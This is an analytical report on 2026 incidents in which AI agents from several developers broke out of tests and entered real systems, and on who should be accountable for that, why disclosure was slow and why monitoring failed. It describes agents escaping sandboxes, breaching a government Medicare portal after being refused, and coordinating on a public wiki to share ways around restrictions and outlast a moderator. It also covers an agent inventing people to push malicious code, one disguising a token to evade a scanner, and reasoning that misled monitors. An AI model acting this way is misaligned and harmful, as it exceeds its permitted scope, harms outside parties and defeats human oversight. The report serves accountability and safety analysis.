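Anthropic comes closest to being the operator here. It regularly ran these tests before releases, using its own prompt, and it kept the transcripts and could stop the tests. But the mistake that let the agent out was in the network, the part of the arrangement the companies have disclosed least about. Anthropic had also told Claude something about that network that neither company had verified.

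Anthropic lists precautions that either company could have taken, such as checking every route to the internet before the test and watching the logs during it. It then writes that it is approaching the fixes as if it alone were responsible, in keeping with a culture of "blameless" reviews. That is a sensible way to get repairs done and a decent way to treat a contractor, but it doesn't help the company whose records the agent deleted find out who left the connection open or whose job it was to check. METR may be able to establish this, since Anthropic has given it access to transcripts and employees and has permitted the employees to share confidential information. Investigators would need the same from Irregular.

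### The same scenario at OpenAI, Google and Meta

Irregular had used the scenario with other customers too. Two days after Anthropic's notice, it told OpenAI that one of OpenAI's models had done much the same thing. In its August 4 post on outside testing, OpenAI (2026) reports that the model was looking for hidden information in what it had been led to believe was a closed simulation. It broke into a real website whose name matched the fictional target's, then found and used credentials for operating the site. Irregular had found no effects beyond the site's data, though its audit was still going on. OpenAI had prompted Anthropic's review by disclosing the Hugging Face breach, and eight days after that disclosure, the review led Irregular to notify OpenAI about another of its models.

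According to Irregular, different models targeted the same real domain on several occasions. One small company was therefore apparently broken into by models from more than one AI developer, all through the same contractor. Even if the company had noticed the intrusions, it would have had little chance of working out whom to contact.

Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems during a test by Irregular in May. Google learned of the breaches from Irregular in late July and decided that they did not require public disclosure, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026). Google confirmed them in September, after The Wall Street Journal reported them. The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks* reports that Gemini guessed a password at a real company that shared the fictional target's name. While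 searching the web for that name, it found other companies' credentials in public repositories and used them to get into more systems. Heather Adkins, Google's vice-president of security engineering, said the model had stopped in all three instances and Google had made sure the three companies knew. A spokesperson said Google had notified the authorities.

Google said it did not announce the breaches because its safety checks had worked as intended, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026). That is hard to accept, because the model had already signed in to three companies' systems before it stopped, and Google heard about it from a contractor about two months later. TechRadar's *Google’s Gemini hacked three companies during Irregular AI ‘capture-the-flag’ testing* quotes a statement in which Adkins also said that the model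 had thought the websites were part of the test. It reports that the agents stopped once they had determined that the systems were outside the test environment.

Meta also had a case from the same tests, and said that it involved neither an escape from a secure environment nor an advanced attack. Constantin (2026) points out in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that Irregular informed all four developers in late July, but they disclosed separately and Google went last. Irregular, which knew about all four cases, waited until its customers had commented publicly before publishing its own detailed account. A contractor would understandably defer to the companies that pay it, but in the meantime outsiders couldn't see that the cases had a common cause.

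The order in which the companies found out also suggests that the roles varied by customer. Anthropic found the breaches in transcripts it held and told Irregular. But Irregular told OpenAI and Google about the breaches in their runs, so it probably had better records of those runs than they did.

### One body in charge: the UK AI Security Institute

On July 25, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) started a hacking test in which it was much clearer who was running the agents. AISI hosted them on its own research systems, set their task and switched off the developers' filters. Anthropic and OpenAI supplied models. AISI had also connected the agents to the internet on purpose, which Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) points out as a difference from the Irregular cases.

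The test compared two simulated networks, using seven models over 122 runs. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unsanctioned actions that agents took on the live internet in 10 of those runs. Mythos 5 accounted for 17 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for two. Most came from one Mythos 5 agent's sustained attempt to get malicious code into a public software project. The agent invented several people and used them to press the project's maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI has found no real-world harm.

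On the morning of July 28, security monitoring detected data leaving a test machine through an anonymity network. Staff began reading the agent's activity within minutes, and within about an hour they had ended every run and isolated the machines. AISI told OpenAI on August 3, six days after the discovery, and published its report the next day. It notified GitHub, where the agent had submitted the code, before publishing. It has also contacted other affected parties, but it gives no dates for these contacts.

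The people who saw the alert worked for AISI, which owned the machines and could end the test, so no contractor had to pass the alarm on to a customer. AISI could also explain why the agents had been able to get out. It had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier, weaker models and, by its own account, did not revisit that judgement quickly enough. AISI names no individual, but it has given a fuller account of the human decision involved than Anthropic or Irregular has given of the open connection.

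Even here, responsibility for the agents' behaviour was hard to divide between developers. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol reused an access token that another company's agent had left publicly visible. The other agent was almost certainly a Claude, since Mythos 5 was the only other model that took unsanctioned actions. A Mythos 5 agent had also left public messages offering to collaborate and explaining how to reuse its accounts, and later agents found and followed these directions. Neither developer could have predicted this by testing only its own model, and only AISI could see both companies' agents.

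### What the agents knew about their limits

The agents in Irregular's tests started from a false statement and had no rule about where to stop. The agents in AISI's test knew they had internet access, and their prompt listed the networks they could attack and several systems that were off limits. According to a summary by the law firm Pinsent Masons, AISI deliberately gave them internet access without spelling out what they must not do with it. AISI explained that such instructions had not clearly been necessary for models with alignment training. In some runs, an error in the prompt also led the agent to believe that no solution existed within its limits.

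Anthropic and AISI, which set the tests, have different omissions to explain. Anthropic assured the model of something it had not checked, while AISI expected the model to supply a rule that the prompt left out. A person in the agents' place would have a fairly good excuse in Anthropic's case, at least until the evidence mounted, but a poor one in AISI's, because few security testers would need a written instruction not to trick a stranger by impersonating people.

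Better instructions would have helped with some models more than others. In September, Anthropic described experiments in which it restarted the models partway through the recorded runs after changing what they could see. When it added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often. Mythos 5 hardly changed its behaviour as the signs of a real network became clearer, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. A sentence about scope might well have protected the company whose name made it a target, but it probably would not have kept the malicious package off the registry.

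### Agents with private owners

Outside a laboratory, the operator may be one person with a rented server. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) set up six agents with OpenClaw, free software that connects a language model to someone's messages, files and schedule. Four agents ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each had an email account and its own isolated machine, with almost no restrictions on what it could do there. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers tried to make the agents misbehave. The operator in this study is the person who sets up an agent and controls its permissions, whom the study calls the "owner". It calls anyone else who talks to the agent a "non-owner".

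The agents complied with most requests from non-owners that did not look openly harmful. One researcher, who had no authority over an agent called Ash, complained about lost emails, said time was running out and asked for a list. Ash sent back 124 email records with senders and subject lines, most of which had nothing to do with the researcher. When asked, it also sent the full text of nine emails. Another agent refused to give out a Social Security number from its owner's mail, then disclosed it along with bank and medical details when a non-owner asked for the whole email. The agents refused some requests, including requests to forge a sender's address and alter stored emails.

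Shapira and colleagues attribute this to the lack of a "stakeholder model", meaning that the agents did not reliably know whom they worked for, who else was involved and what they owed to each. OpenClaw's prompt identifies the owner, but the model cannot verify who that is. The owner's instructions and a stranger's messages both reach the model as text. The agents tended to satisfy whoever had messaged them most recently or was most urgent or insistent.

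On another occasion, a non-owner asked Ash to delete an email that contained a secret. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, so it offered to reset the whole account. The non-owner agreed twice, and nobody asked the owner. The reset destroyed the owner's mail setup on the machine but left the email on the mail company's server. For this case, the study considers the responsibility of the non-owner, the agent, the owner who set no access controls, the makers of OpenClaw and the developer of the model. It concludes more generally that "no single human actor can reasonably claim responsibility" for some of these outcomes.

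That conclusion is too pessimistic about the 124 emails. The researcher asked for other people's mail under false pretences, and a person who did that outside an experiment would be an ordinary culprit, though possibly hard to identify. The conclusion fits the reset better, because the non-owner wanted only one email deleted, the owner knew nothing about it, and the agent destroyed far more than it was asked to.

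The study looked for examples of failure and did not measure how often failures happen. People also started most of the agents' actions, so the study shows more about whom agents obey than about how they behave when left alone for weeks. However, it used OpenClaw agents, which can rewrite their own standing instructions, so after a few months the owner may not be able to show what the original instructions were.

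### Should the operator answer, or the developer?

One argument for holding the operator accountable comes from Irregular's tests, in which models from four developers broke into real companies. The cases had the test environment in common. Irregular similarly argues that the real domain lacked basic protections, that most leading models could have broken into it, and that the incident is weak evidence about any particular model. A closed connection would have protected the domain from all of these models.

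AISI's figures support the opposite view, because the models behaved very differently in broadly the same environment. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of the 43 runs it took part in, GPT-5.6 Sol took two in one of its 35 runs, and the other five models took none in 44 runs. The comparison is rough, because later agents picked up what earlier ones had left behind, and the faulty prompts may not have been spread evenly across the models. Still, an operator familiar only with the five models that took none would have had little reason to expect an agent to invent people.

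In July, Anthropic judged its incidents to be closer to an operational failure than a failure of the model. In September, it withdrew that judgement and attributed them to two forms of misalignment: recklessness in pursuit of a task, and a habit of interpreting evidence in whatever way let the model continue. The change matters for accountability because Anthropic and Irregular would share responsibility for an operational failure, whereas Anthropic alone trained the model. Anthropic deserves credit for settling on the explanation less favourable to itself.

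Anthropic had reported milder forms of both tendencies in the documents it publishes with new models. Its pre-release checks had not revealed anything this severe, but it had never tried an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within the rules. When it built one afterwards, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic could have foreseen the behaviour, in the sense that it had the early signs and the means to follow them up, but it did not, which weakens the claim that developers are the ones who know how their models may behave.

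The operator of a hacking test needs only enough foresight to realise that an agent told to break into something, and given internet access, may break into something real. AISI similarly writes that containment should not depend on the model choosing to respect its boundaries. The operator should therefore answer to the affected party, with a prompt warning and an explanation, and the developer should answer for any dangerous tendency it knew about but did not disclose to the operator. Where two companies share the operator's role, they need to name the one that will answer to the affected party before the test starts, much as Thompson wanted organisations to name their overseers in advance. OpenAI has promised to review how it agrees scope, internet access, stop conditions and incident notices with outside testers, and Anthropic has set requirements for partners that test unreleased models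 without safeguards. The companies can settle in their contracts how to divide the cost.

This reasoning is much less persuasive for the owner of a personal agent. Cutting the agent off from the internet would make it useless, and an ordinary owner has no security team and cannot know how the model will respond to a stranger who sounds urgent. The developer and the makers of the agent software can study that across thousands of owners. An owner who gives an agent access to a mailbox should be accountable for that choice, but the companies that sell or distribute such agents have a better chance of preventing future leaks.

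## Why were the Medicare breach and the wiki takeover disclosed so late?

OpenAI was both developer and operator in two other incidents in 2026, so it was clear which company should answer for them. In June, one of its agents got into an Australian government statistics portal. Between May and July, its agents filled a dormant German wiki with thousands of messages to one another. Both incidents began before the Hugging Face breach, but the public didn't learn of them until September, more than three months after each had started.

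### A question about medical spending

Services Australia is the agency that runs Medicare, the country's public health insurance system. Researchers use one of its websites, the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, to look up aggregate figures on health care. On June 18, during an internal evaluation, OpenAI asked an agent to research public medical spending. The agent ran on an unreleased model that lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models.

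The most detailed account is Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the Australian government tabled in parliament in November. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then turned to the Medicare portal. It seems to have started with routine requests for statistics, some of which the portal rejected. It then used a flaw in the portal to get in without an account or password. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes Prime Minister Anthony Albanese as saying the agent "didn't accept 'no' for an answer".

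Once inside, the agent read parts of the portal's program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server. It also retrieved statistics that were not public. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records, personal information or passwords, deleted anything, or kept a way to get back in. Jose and Thomas reported for Reuters that the portal held no individual claims, bank details or medical histories.

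It took longer to establish how many other sites were involved. When the government announced the breach, Albanese named three more websites that OpenAI's models might have interacted with, including the Institute's. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called those interactions "entirely normal". That description fits the Institute's case poorly, given the failed attempt to get its non-public data. By October 6, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data in at least five federal and state government websites, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026).

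Unlike the agents in ExploitGym and Irregular's tests, this agent had not been asked to break into anything, and someone who asks for spending figures has much less reason to expect a break-in. But agents on ordinary tasks had already bypassed their restrictions in May, and an internal team at OpenAI had seen signs of it.

### 54 days to find it, 30 to report it

The usual dates for the breach and the notice, June 18 and September 10, are 84 days apart. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by August 11, or August 12 in Australia. That gives a detection lag of 54 days and a notification lag of 30. (The first two dates are American and the last is Australian. On a single clock, the notification lag is 29 days.)

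OpenAI detected the breach late partly because it did not start looking until about a month after it happened. It found the breach in a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", which it started after its agents attacked Hugging Face. Without that attack, OpenAI might never have searched these runs.

This kind of search also works only for runs whose records the company has kept. Anthropic told an Australian parliamentary inquiry in October that it had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no unauthorised contact with Australian government systems. But Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) notes that Anthropic could not say whether its customers' agents had done anything similar, and cited its "zero data retention" policy.

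OpenAI blamed the delay between discovery and notification on "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, gave the inquiry the same reason on October 6. He conceded that the company should have told the affected parties much sooner, and said it had learned that it was better to inform them even with partial information.

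Checking the facts explains some delay, but probably not a month. Services Australia confirmed the flaw within five days of the email's arrival, including a weekend. OpenAI had a broader job, because it had to work out everything the agent had done. But Anthropic had needed only three days to write to the organisations its models had entered, and OpenAI itself had contacted Hugging Face within a day. In a first notice, a company only has to tell the affected party that an agent got in, where and when.

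The number of cases may better explain the delay, although Kwon did not give that reason. By early October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about incidents involving misaligned agents. It was using AI models to review about 50 petabytes of data, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. Perhaps the Medicare case spent part of August in a queue. If so, whoever managed the queue should have put a case involving a foreign government's health portal near the front, even if the agent had taken nothing sensitive.

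OpenAI also had at least one good opportunity to mention the breach in person. Marles met Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, about a week before the government received formal notice, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. By then the security team had known for about three weeks. It isn't clear whether Altman knew. The email went out five days after Reuters reported that OpenAI had kept the wiki incident quiet. The publicity may have led OpenAI to send it sooner, but the timing would also fit if OpenAI had simply finished its checks that week.

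### An email to a public mailbox

The address and wording of OpenAI's notice made a break-in look like a helpful report. OpenAI sent the email to an address that Services Australia uses to collect tips about security flaws from the public. It described a "security vulnerability" and wrote that an OpenAI model had "identified a way" to give the server instructions, much as an outside researcher who had found the flaw might have done. OpenAI did disclose that its model had read files and created one, and it offered a briefing and supporting evidence.

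The agency's cybersecurity staff found the email almost 36 hours later, during a daily check of the inbox. On Monday, September 14, they started testing whether the flaw was real. They confirmed it on September 15 and rated the incident's impact as low. The same day, they referred the matter to the Australian Signals Directorate, the government's digital intelligence agency, and took the portal offline. The prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute did not hear about the breach until September 19.

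Albanese announced the Medicare breach on September 24, Australian time, from New York. He said the delay was "way too long" and also objected to how OpenAI had made contact. In November, he and three ministers called the disclosure "inadequate" in a joint release, as reported in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026).

The mailbox accounts for only a small part of the delay, though the complaint about it is fair. Staff at Services Australia had the email in front of them on September 11, and it contained the main facts. They took another eight days to get the news to the prime minister's office, largely because they treated the breach as a software flaw to fix. OpenAI's responders had taken a similarly narrow view of the package store on July 5.

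The government had its own reasons to delay public disclosure. On September 18, a ministerial staffer saw news reports about OpenAI's new disclosure timetable and wondered whether the company would soon disclose the breach. Garrett McDonald, the agency's chief information security officer, wrote that he would seek OpenAI's agreement to publish nothing "without mutual agreement". A short silence was reasonable while staff checked the logs for further damage, but the government waited two weeks after the email to tell the public. For part of that time, it was also trying to control when OpenAI could disclose the breach.

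### Why did the agency not notice?

Services Australia did not know that an agent had entered its server until OpenAI wrote to it. At the inquiry, Kwon agreed with a suggestion that the breach "might not have been discovered" otherwise. Unlike Hugging Face, the agency depended entirely on OpenAI to learn of the breach, and the flaw stayed open to anyone else who found it while OpenAI carried out its checks.

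Albanese said in September that the investigation would examine why government systems had missed the intrusion. Some of the likely reasons were already known. The portal was old, and the minister responsible, Katy Gallagher, has since asked for its data to be moved to the government's better-protected open data site. An earlier national audit had rated Services Australia's arrangements for managing cyber incidents as only "partly effective", according to CyberMaterial. The agency agreed to ten recommendations, according to the Australian National Audit Office. On August 11, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) warned organisations with online services that AI agents might find and exploit flaws "at speed and scale". OpenAI's security team had recorded such a case by then, but no one in the Australian government knew about it.

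The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet led a rapid review of the incident with several other bodies. One was Services Australia, whose staff knew the portal best but were helping to review their own failure.

On November 10, the government published and accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations but withheld the report. Albanese suggested this was for national security reasons, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Marles said the report makes clear Australia has "really good cybersecurity protections in place right now". Without the report, outsiders cannot reconcile this claim with an agency's failure to notice a break-in for twelve weeks. As of early December, the government has not publicly answered the question Albanese raised in September.

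The recommendations mostly concern what AI companies must do in future. They include considering mandatory reporting within a fixed time, protections for companies that report incidents and near misses, and a new criminal offence for developers that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harmful conduct by their models. The government also plans a regulator that can impose significant penalties, and intends to bring AI legislation to parliament in 2027. HeadTopics reports that the federal police had not opened an investigation into the June breach because nobody had formally reported a crime.

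OpenAI and Anthropic told the inquiry that they would welcome mandatory reporting. They also acknowledged that they currently decide for themselves whether to disclose such incidents, according to ČT24's *Austrálie zpřísní dohled nad umělou inteligencí, reaguje na incident spojený s OpenAI*.

### The German wiki

DSEwiki is a German-language site for programmers that anyone can edit, though almost no one was editing it by 2026. In late May, agents that OpenAI was testing on web research tasks began to use it as a message board. OpenAI had meant them to read the web but not write to it. Their tasks had a time limit, and the agents seem to have left answers on the site to help one another finish in time.

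The evidence comes mainly from *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, a report by Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen of the Nightingale collective, a group of independent researchers. Willison (2026) summarises their chronology in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*. Agents posted test edits on one wiki on May 11 and started leaving lists of links on another, DSEwiki, on May 24. On June 2, a moderator noticed the posts and removed them as spam. From June 16, agents made about 13,000 edits in a week. They shared answers and ways around OpenAI's restrictions.

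On June 19, the agents worked out that the moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order. They warned one another and made backup copies under names beginning with "ZZZ", which the moderator would reach last. Activity stopped on June 22, apart from a final burst on July 1 and 2.

Published figures for the size of the episode differ partly because they count different things. The researchers found roughly 18,000 posts, while Reuters counted more than 15,000 edits, according to tbreak. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports that the posts were made over six weeks under 3,700 distinct names that agents gave themselves. The number of agents could be higher or lower, since an agent can use several names or share one. Some reports give the duration as two months, which is about right if it includes the test edits on the other wiki.

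The researchers had no access to OpenAI's records. After the Hugging Face breach, they looked for traces of AI agents elsewhere on the internet. They asked Kimi K3, a Chinese language model, what kinds of website an agent with read-only access might still be able to write to. Its answers included old wikis, which led the researchers to DSEwiki, where the agents' messages were still public.

The researchers had to combine several clues to work out whose agents they were. About half of the accounts had names that suggested a link to OpenAI. Server logs showed that much of the traffic came through Microsoft's cloud service, which OpenAI uses, and that OpenAI employees visited repeatedly after the activity began. The names and the cloud traffic prove little, because an agent can call itself anything and Microsoft has many other cloud customers. The employees' visits are stronger evidence. OpenAI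 confirmed its role after the report came out on September 4.

Other volunteers had found more sites within days. Fortune (2026) reported that agents apparently built by OpenAI had posted messages and shared data on several of them. A few volunteers using public data were finding incidents that the operator had not found or not disclosed.

### Who at OpenAI knew?

Reuters reported on September 4, citing two people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI officials had learned of the wiki incident "weeks ago" and kept it quiet while executives dealt with the Hugging Face breach. Four people told Reuters that some investigators had wanted to look more closely at a broader pattern of agent activity, but had met resistance from others in the company, including legal advisers. An OpenAI spokesperson denied that the legal team "discouraged investigation of the incident".

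Willison calls this denial "quite narrow". It covers only the legal team and does not address whether other people resisted a wider investigation or when senior staff found out. Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* reports that OpenAI did not immediately respond when asked what it had known and why it had waited until after the Reuters story to discuss the matter. But the case against the company rests on anonymous sources, and nobody has published a document that would confirm or refute it.

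Some people at OpenAI may have known much earlier than August. Willison presumes that activity stopped on June 22 because OpenAI shut the agents down, though the tests could also have simply ended. If OpenAI did shut them down, someone may have seen what the agents were doing more than two weeks before the ExploitGym tests restarted. The employees who visited the wiki may also have known, because anyone who read the pages could have seen agents sharing ways around their restrictions. The visits don't show whether the employees reported this, or to whom.

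Willison also finds it hard to see why OpenAI would cover up something that anyone could read on a public website. The silence may instead have resulted from how OpenAI classified the incident. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* reports that OpenAI treated it as a case of misalignment, similar to others it had already shared, whereas it handled the Hugging Face breach under its usual procedure for security incidents. In a security incident, the responders look for the affected party and warn them. Researchers who find an interesting example of misalignment may save it for a future paper. OpenAI could therefore have left the wiki's moderator uninformed without anybody deciding to hide anything, though this would not explain the resistance that Reuters' sources described.

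### Was it a security incident?

OpenAI had some grounds for its classification. DSEwiki invites the public to edit it, so the first posts were closer to spam than to a break-in. The agents are not known to have taken any private data, and The Next Web argues that an episode like this fits none of the categories in the European code of practice that OpenAI has signed.

The argument becomes much weaker after June 2. The moderator had shown that the posts were unwelcome by deleting them, so when the agents made backup copies to survive the deletions, they were using the site against the wishes of the person who controlled it. The Medicare agent similarly carried on after the portal had refused its requests. OpenAI's own restriction had also failed, since agents it had limited to reading were writing thousands of posts. A security team would want to know about that failure even if OpenAI had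 owned the wiki.

The two cases went wrong at different stages.

| | Medicare portal | DSEwiki |
|---|---|---|
| Activity began | June 18 | May 24 |
| Affected party noticed | September 11, from OpenAI's email | June 2, when the moderator removed posts |
| OpenAI knew | By August 11 | Weeks before September 4, according to Reuters |
| OpenAI told the affected party | September 10 | Not public |
| Public learned | September 24, from the government | September 4, from researchers and Reuters |

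In both cases, OpenAI had the information that the affected organisations lacked. The wiki's moderator spotted the problem within nine days but had little chance of knowing that the spam came from a leading AI company's tests. Services Australia did not notice the breach, though it knew at once whom to ask when it heard. OpenAI found the Medicare breach late, recognised it as a security matter and then took a month to report it. It knew about the activity on the wiki but did not think that it called for a report.

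A deadline that starts when the operator discovers a breach would have helped Services Australia, because it could have cut the 30 days after discovery to a few. It would not have shortened the 54 days before discovery, and it would not have helped the wiki's moderator if OpenAI could still classify the matter as research. Apparently anticipating this problem, the Australian review recommends that the government consider mandatory reporting of "misaligned behaviour" as well as cyber incidents, which would make the operator's classification matter much less.

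## Why does monitoring miss what agents do for weeks?

OpenAI took 54 days to find the Medicare breach, and Anthropic took about seven months to find the one from January. Both companies had the evidence the whole time in the agents' stored transcripts. An agent that writes out its reasoning and logs every command leaves a much fuller record than most human intruders do. But the record only helps if a person or program checks it soon enough and for the right signs.

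### Four kinds of monitoring

Companies monitor agents in four main ways, and each would have shown something different about the bookkeeper's agent in the invented case.

Network and identity alerts come from ordinary security tools that track traffic between machines and the use of logins. At the accounting-software firm, such a tool might have reported a connection to an unfamiliar server on the fourth day. It would not have shown why the agent made the connection, and a firm whose agents open thousands of web pages a day would get many similar reports. OpenAI relied on tools of this general kind in the summer. According to OpenAI, the alerts of June 27, July 5 and July 19 concerned scanning, an outage and odd use of credentials, all inside its own network, and none concerned Hugging Face.

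A check on single actions examines each command before the agent runs it, and can block it or ask the user. In OpenAI's coding product, a feature called auto-review has a second model review any action that needs extra permissions. A check like this might have stopped the bookkeeper's agent from logging in if someone had written a rule about passwords found in old messages.

In chain-of-thought monitoring, a second model reviews the agent's written reasoning along with its actions. If the agent had written that the haulier probably wouldn't mind, the monitor could have flagged the remark even though the login looked routine. A whole-run review compares everything the agent has done with what the user asked for. It could have flagged that the bookkeeper asked for matched invoices, but by the fifth day the agent was holding the delivery records of forty other customers.

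OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for businesses that build on its models, says that the company's monitor works asynchronously, so the agent carries on while the monitor reviews what it has done. A harmful action may be complete before the monitor flags it, and stopping the agent does not reverse it. The monitor also covers only one of the two interfaces the guide discusses for connecting a customer's software to the model. Even there, it can stop a run automatically only if the software preserves the conversation in certain ways. Otherwise the customer gets at most an alert, and only after setting up a way to receive it. A firm that builds on the model could easily overestimate its protection.

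### Acceptable steps, unacceptable result

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 20, 2026) gives the clearest account of why long runs are hard to monitor. It describes an internal model designed to work alone for very long periods. About two months earlier, OpenAI had announced that this model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known geometry problem. When a sandbox blocked the model, it often kept trying, whereas earlier models gave up and went back to the user.

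In one test, the model worked on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and it found a real improvement. It had been told to post its results only on Slack, but the contest rules tell entrants to submit on GitHub, which is public, and the model followed those. It spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox, got out and submitted its entry. OpenAI soon closed the submission, but other entrants had already seen it, and six later record-breaking entries cite it, including one by a Claude model. *V and V takes on OpenAI's long-horizon incidents*, a forum post about testing methods, points out that such conflicts are common because agents constantly read documents that contain instructions. For example, a user may say "don't publish" while the project's release guide ends with the command to publish.

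On another occasion, the model was trying to solve a problem and noticed that other systems had submitted correct solutions, which were private. It tried to get them from the server that ran the test. A scanner detected a login token and blocked the attempt, so the model disguised the token and continued. It hid none of this from its user, and wrote in both its comments and its reasoning that it wanted to get around the scanner.

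The scanner blocked what its designers built it to block, but it looked for only one thing in one place, so it missed the disguised token. A reviewer with the whole sequence would have seen that the agent understood the refusal and looked for a way past it. The Medicare agent did much the same when the portal rejected its requests.

Agents also follow their instructions less reliably as a run gets longer. OpenAI found that its models got worse at remembering them. Anthropic measured a similar effect when it replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run and inserted a reminder to touch only the systems named in the task. The model stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when the reminder came three steps earlier. A warning at the start of a nine-day job may have very little effect by the fourth day.

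OpenAI paused access to its long-running model, turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to retain instructions, and made long sessions easier for users to inspect. It also built a monitor that reviews the whole run as it develops. The monitor can pause the run and alert the user, who decides whether the agent continues.

OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misaligned actions, though OpenAI gives no figures, and it judged everything they missed to be of low severity. In one of the missed cases, the model tried without good reason to get into other employees' machines, and failed. That may count as minor inside one company, but it would have been an attempted breach if the machines had belonged to another company. *V and V takes on OpenAI's long-horizon incidents*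 objects that the replays are based on known failures, and proposes mapping the range of situations an agent might meet and testing across all of them. The criticism is fair, although known failures were a sensible place to start.

An agent's excuses can also mislead a monitor that reviews a whole run. In the run where Mythos 5 published its malicious package, it took almost 1,900 actions and kept writing that the internet it had reached was a simulation. Anthropic later showed separate copies of the model the result of each action on its own. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system, but during the run the model had clearly said so after only about 1% of its actions. Anthropic also tested new monitors that review an agent's reasoning after the fact. These monitors caught the other incidents but missed this one because the model's reasoning persuaded them that nothing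 was real.

An agent's reasoning helps a monitor when the agent is candid, as in the scanner case, but misleads it when the agent has convinced itself of something false. A second reviewer that sees the actions and their results without the reasoning might have done better with Mythos 5. The 79% figure is some evidence for this, though Anthropic had asked those copies directly whether the evidence looked real, which is easier than spotting the problem unprompted.

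### The tests that nobody monitored

OpenAI had restored access to the long-running model several weeks before July 20, so it probably had a working whole-run monitor by July 7, when it restarted the ExploitGym tests. But its monitors of agents' reasoning did not cover those tests. According to OpenAI, these monitors covered many of its main training runs and a large majority of its internal coding agents. OpenAI had built the monitoring programme around employees' use of coding agents and added research workloads later.

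The gap left the most dangerous agents with the least supervision. The coding agents were doing routine engineering, while the ExploitGym agents were told to hack and had fewer safeguards and enough computing budget to continue for days.

Anthropic had a similar gap. It lists real-time monitoring of the test logs among the measures that could have prevented its breaches or made them less likely. Each run involved 10 to 34 hours of active work, so someone who checked the logs every eight hours would have had at least one chance to interrupt each one.

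OpenAI has since tested the monitoring system it was using by late August and found that it would have caught the early activity and paged the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. The page would have come by July 10 at the latest, about nine days before the alert that led OpenAI to stop the tests. The finding is believable, since some agents had written that what they saw was "clearly unethical".

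However, OpenAI had used its investigation to make the monitor better at recognising this kind of behaviour, so the same incident was a fairly easy test. A harder test would use the monitor as it stood in early July and count how many other alarms it raised that week among tens of thousands of agents whose job was hacking. OpenAI's summary of the incident doesn't include that count. Staff also have to act on an alarm, and OpenAI's staff had already seen one on June 27 and let the run continue. The finding does show that the transcripts contained enough evidence for an automated monitor to detect the behaviour if it was set up to look for it.

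OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in training or testing. For its more powerful Astra models, the requirement covers all tool use.

### Removing safeguards also removes alarms

A safeguard that blocks a dangerous action also reveals the attempt. When OpenAI and Anthropic switched off safeguards to measure what their models could do, they lost this information. OpenAI later applied auto-review to some runs from the Hugging Face incident and found it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each. In Anthropic's tests, the classifiers it ships with Claude Fable 5 would have blocked its three main incidents, and the automatic checks in its coding product would have blocked two of them.

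A monitor that only recorded its findings would have kept some of it, but some safeguards make poor alarms in a hacking test. OpenAI writes that its production classifiers would have marked the high-risk ExploitGym work as unsafe. They would presumably have flagged well-behaved agents too, because hacking was the task, so their alerts would not have helped anyone find the few agents that had left the sandbox.

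A useful monitor for such a test has to check whom the agent is attacking. This requires a list of permitted targets, but none of Anthropic's prompts in the four incidents stated which systems were in scope. A monitor or person reading those runs would have had to infer from the scenario whether a given company was a permitted target.

### Graders that passed bad behaviour

When an agent finishes a training or test task, an automated grader, often another AI model, scores the result. The grader may well be the only check on the run at the time, and it usually looks for a correct answer, which an agent can reach by improper means.

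*OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) describes a case from June that OpenAI rated critical. An internal model downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website that had at first refused its request. The model's reasoning included doubts, at several points, about whether this was ethical. The grader did not consistently flag the behaviour. It marked some responses correct and others incorrect, so anyone who looked only at the scores would have seen an ordinary mix of passes and failures.

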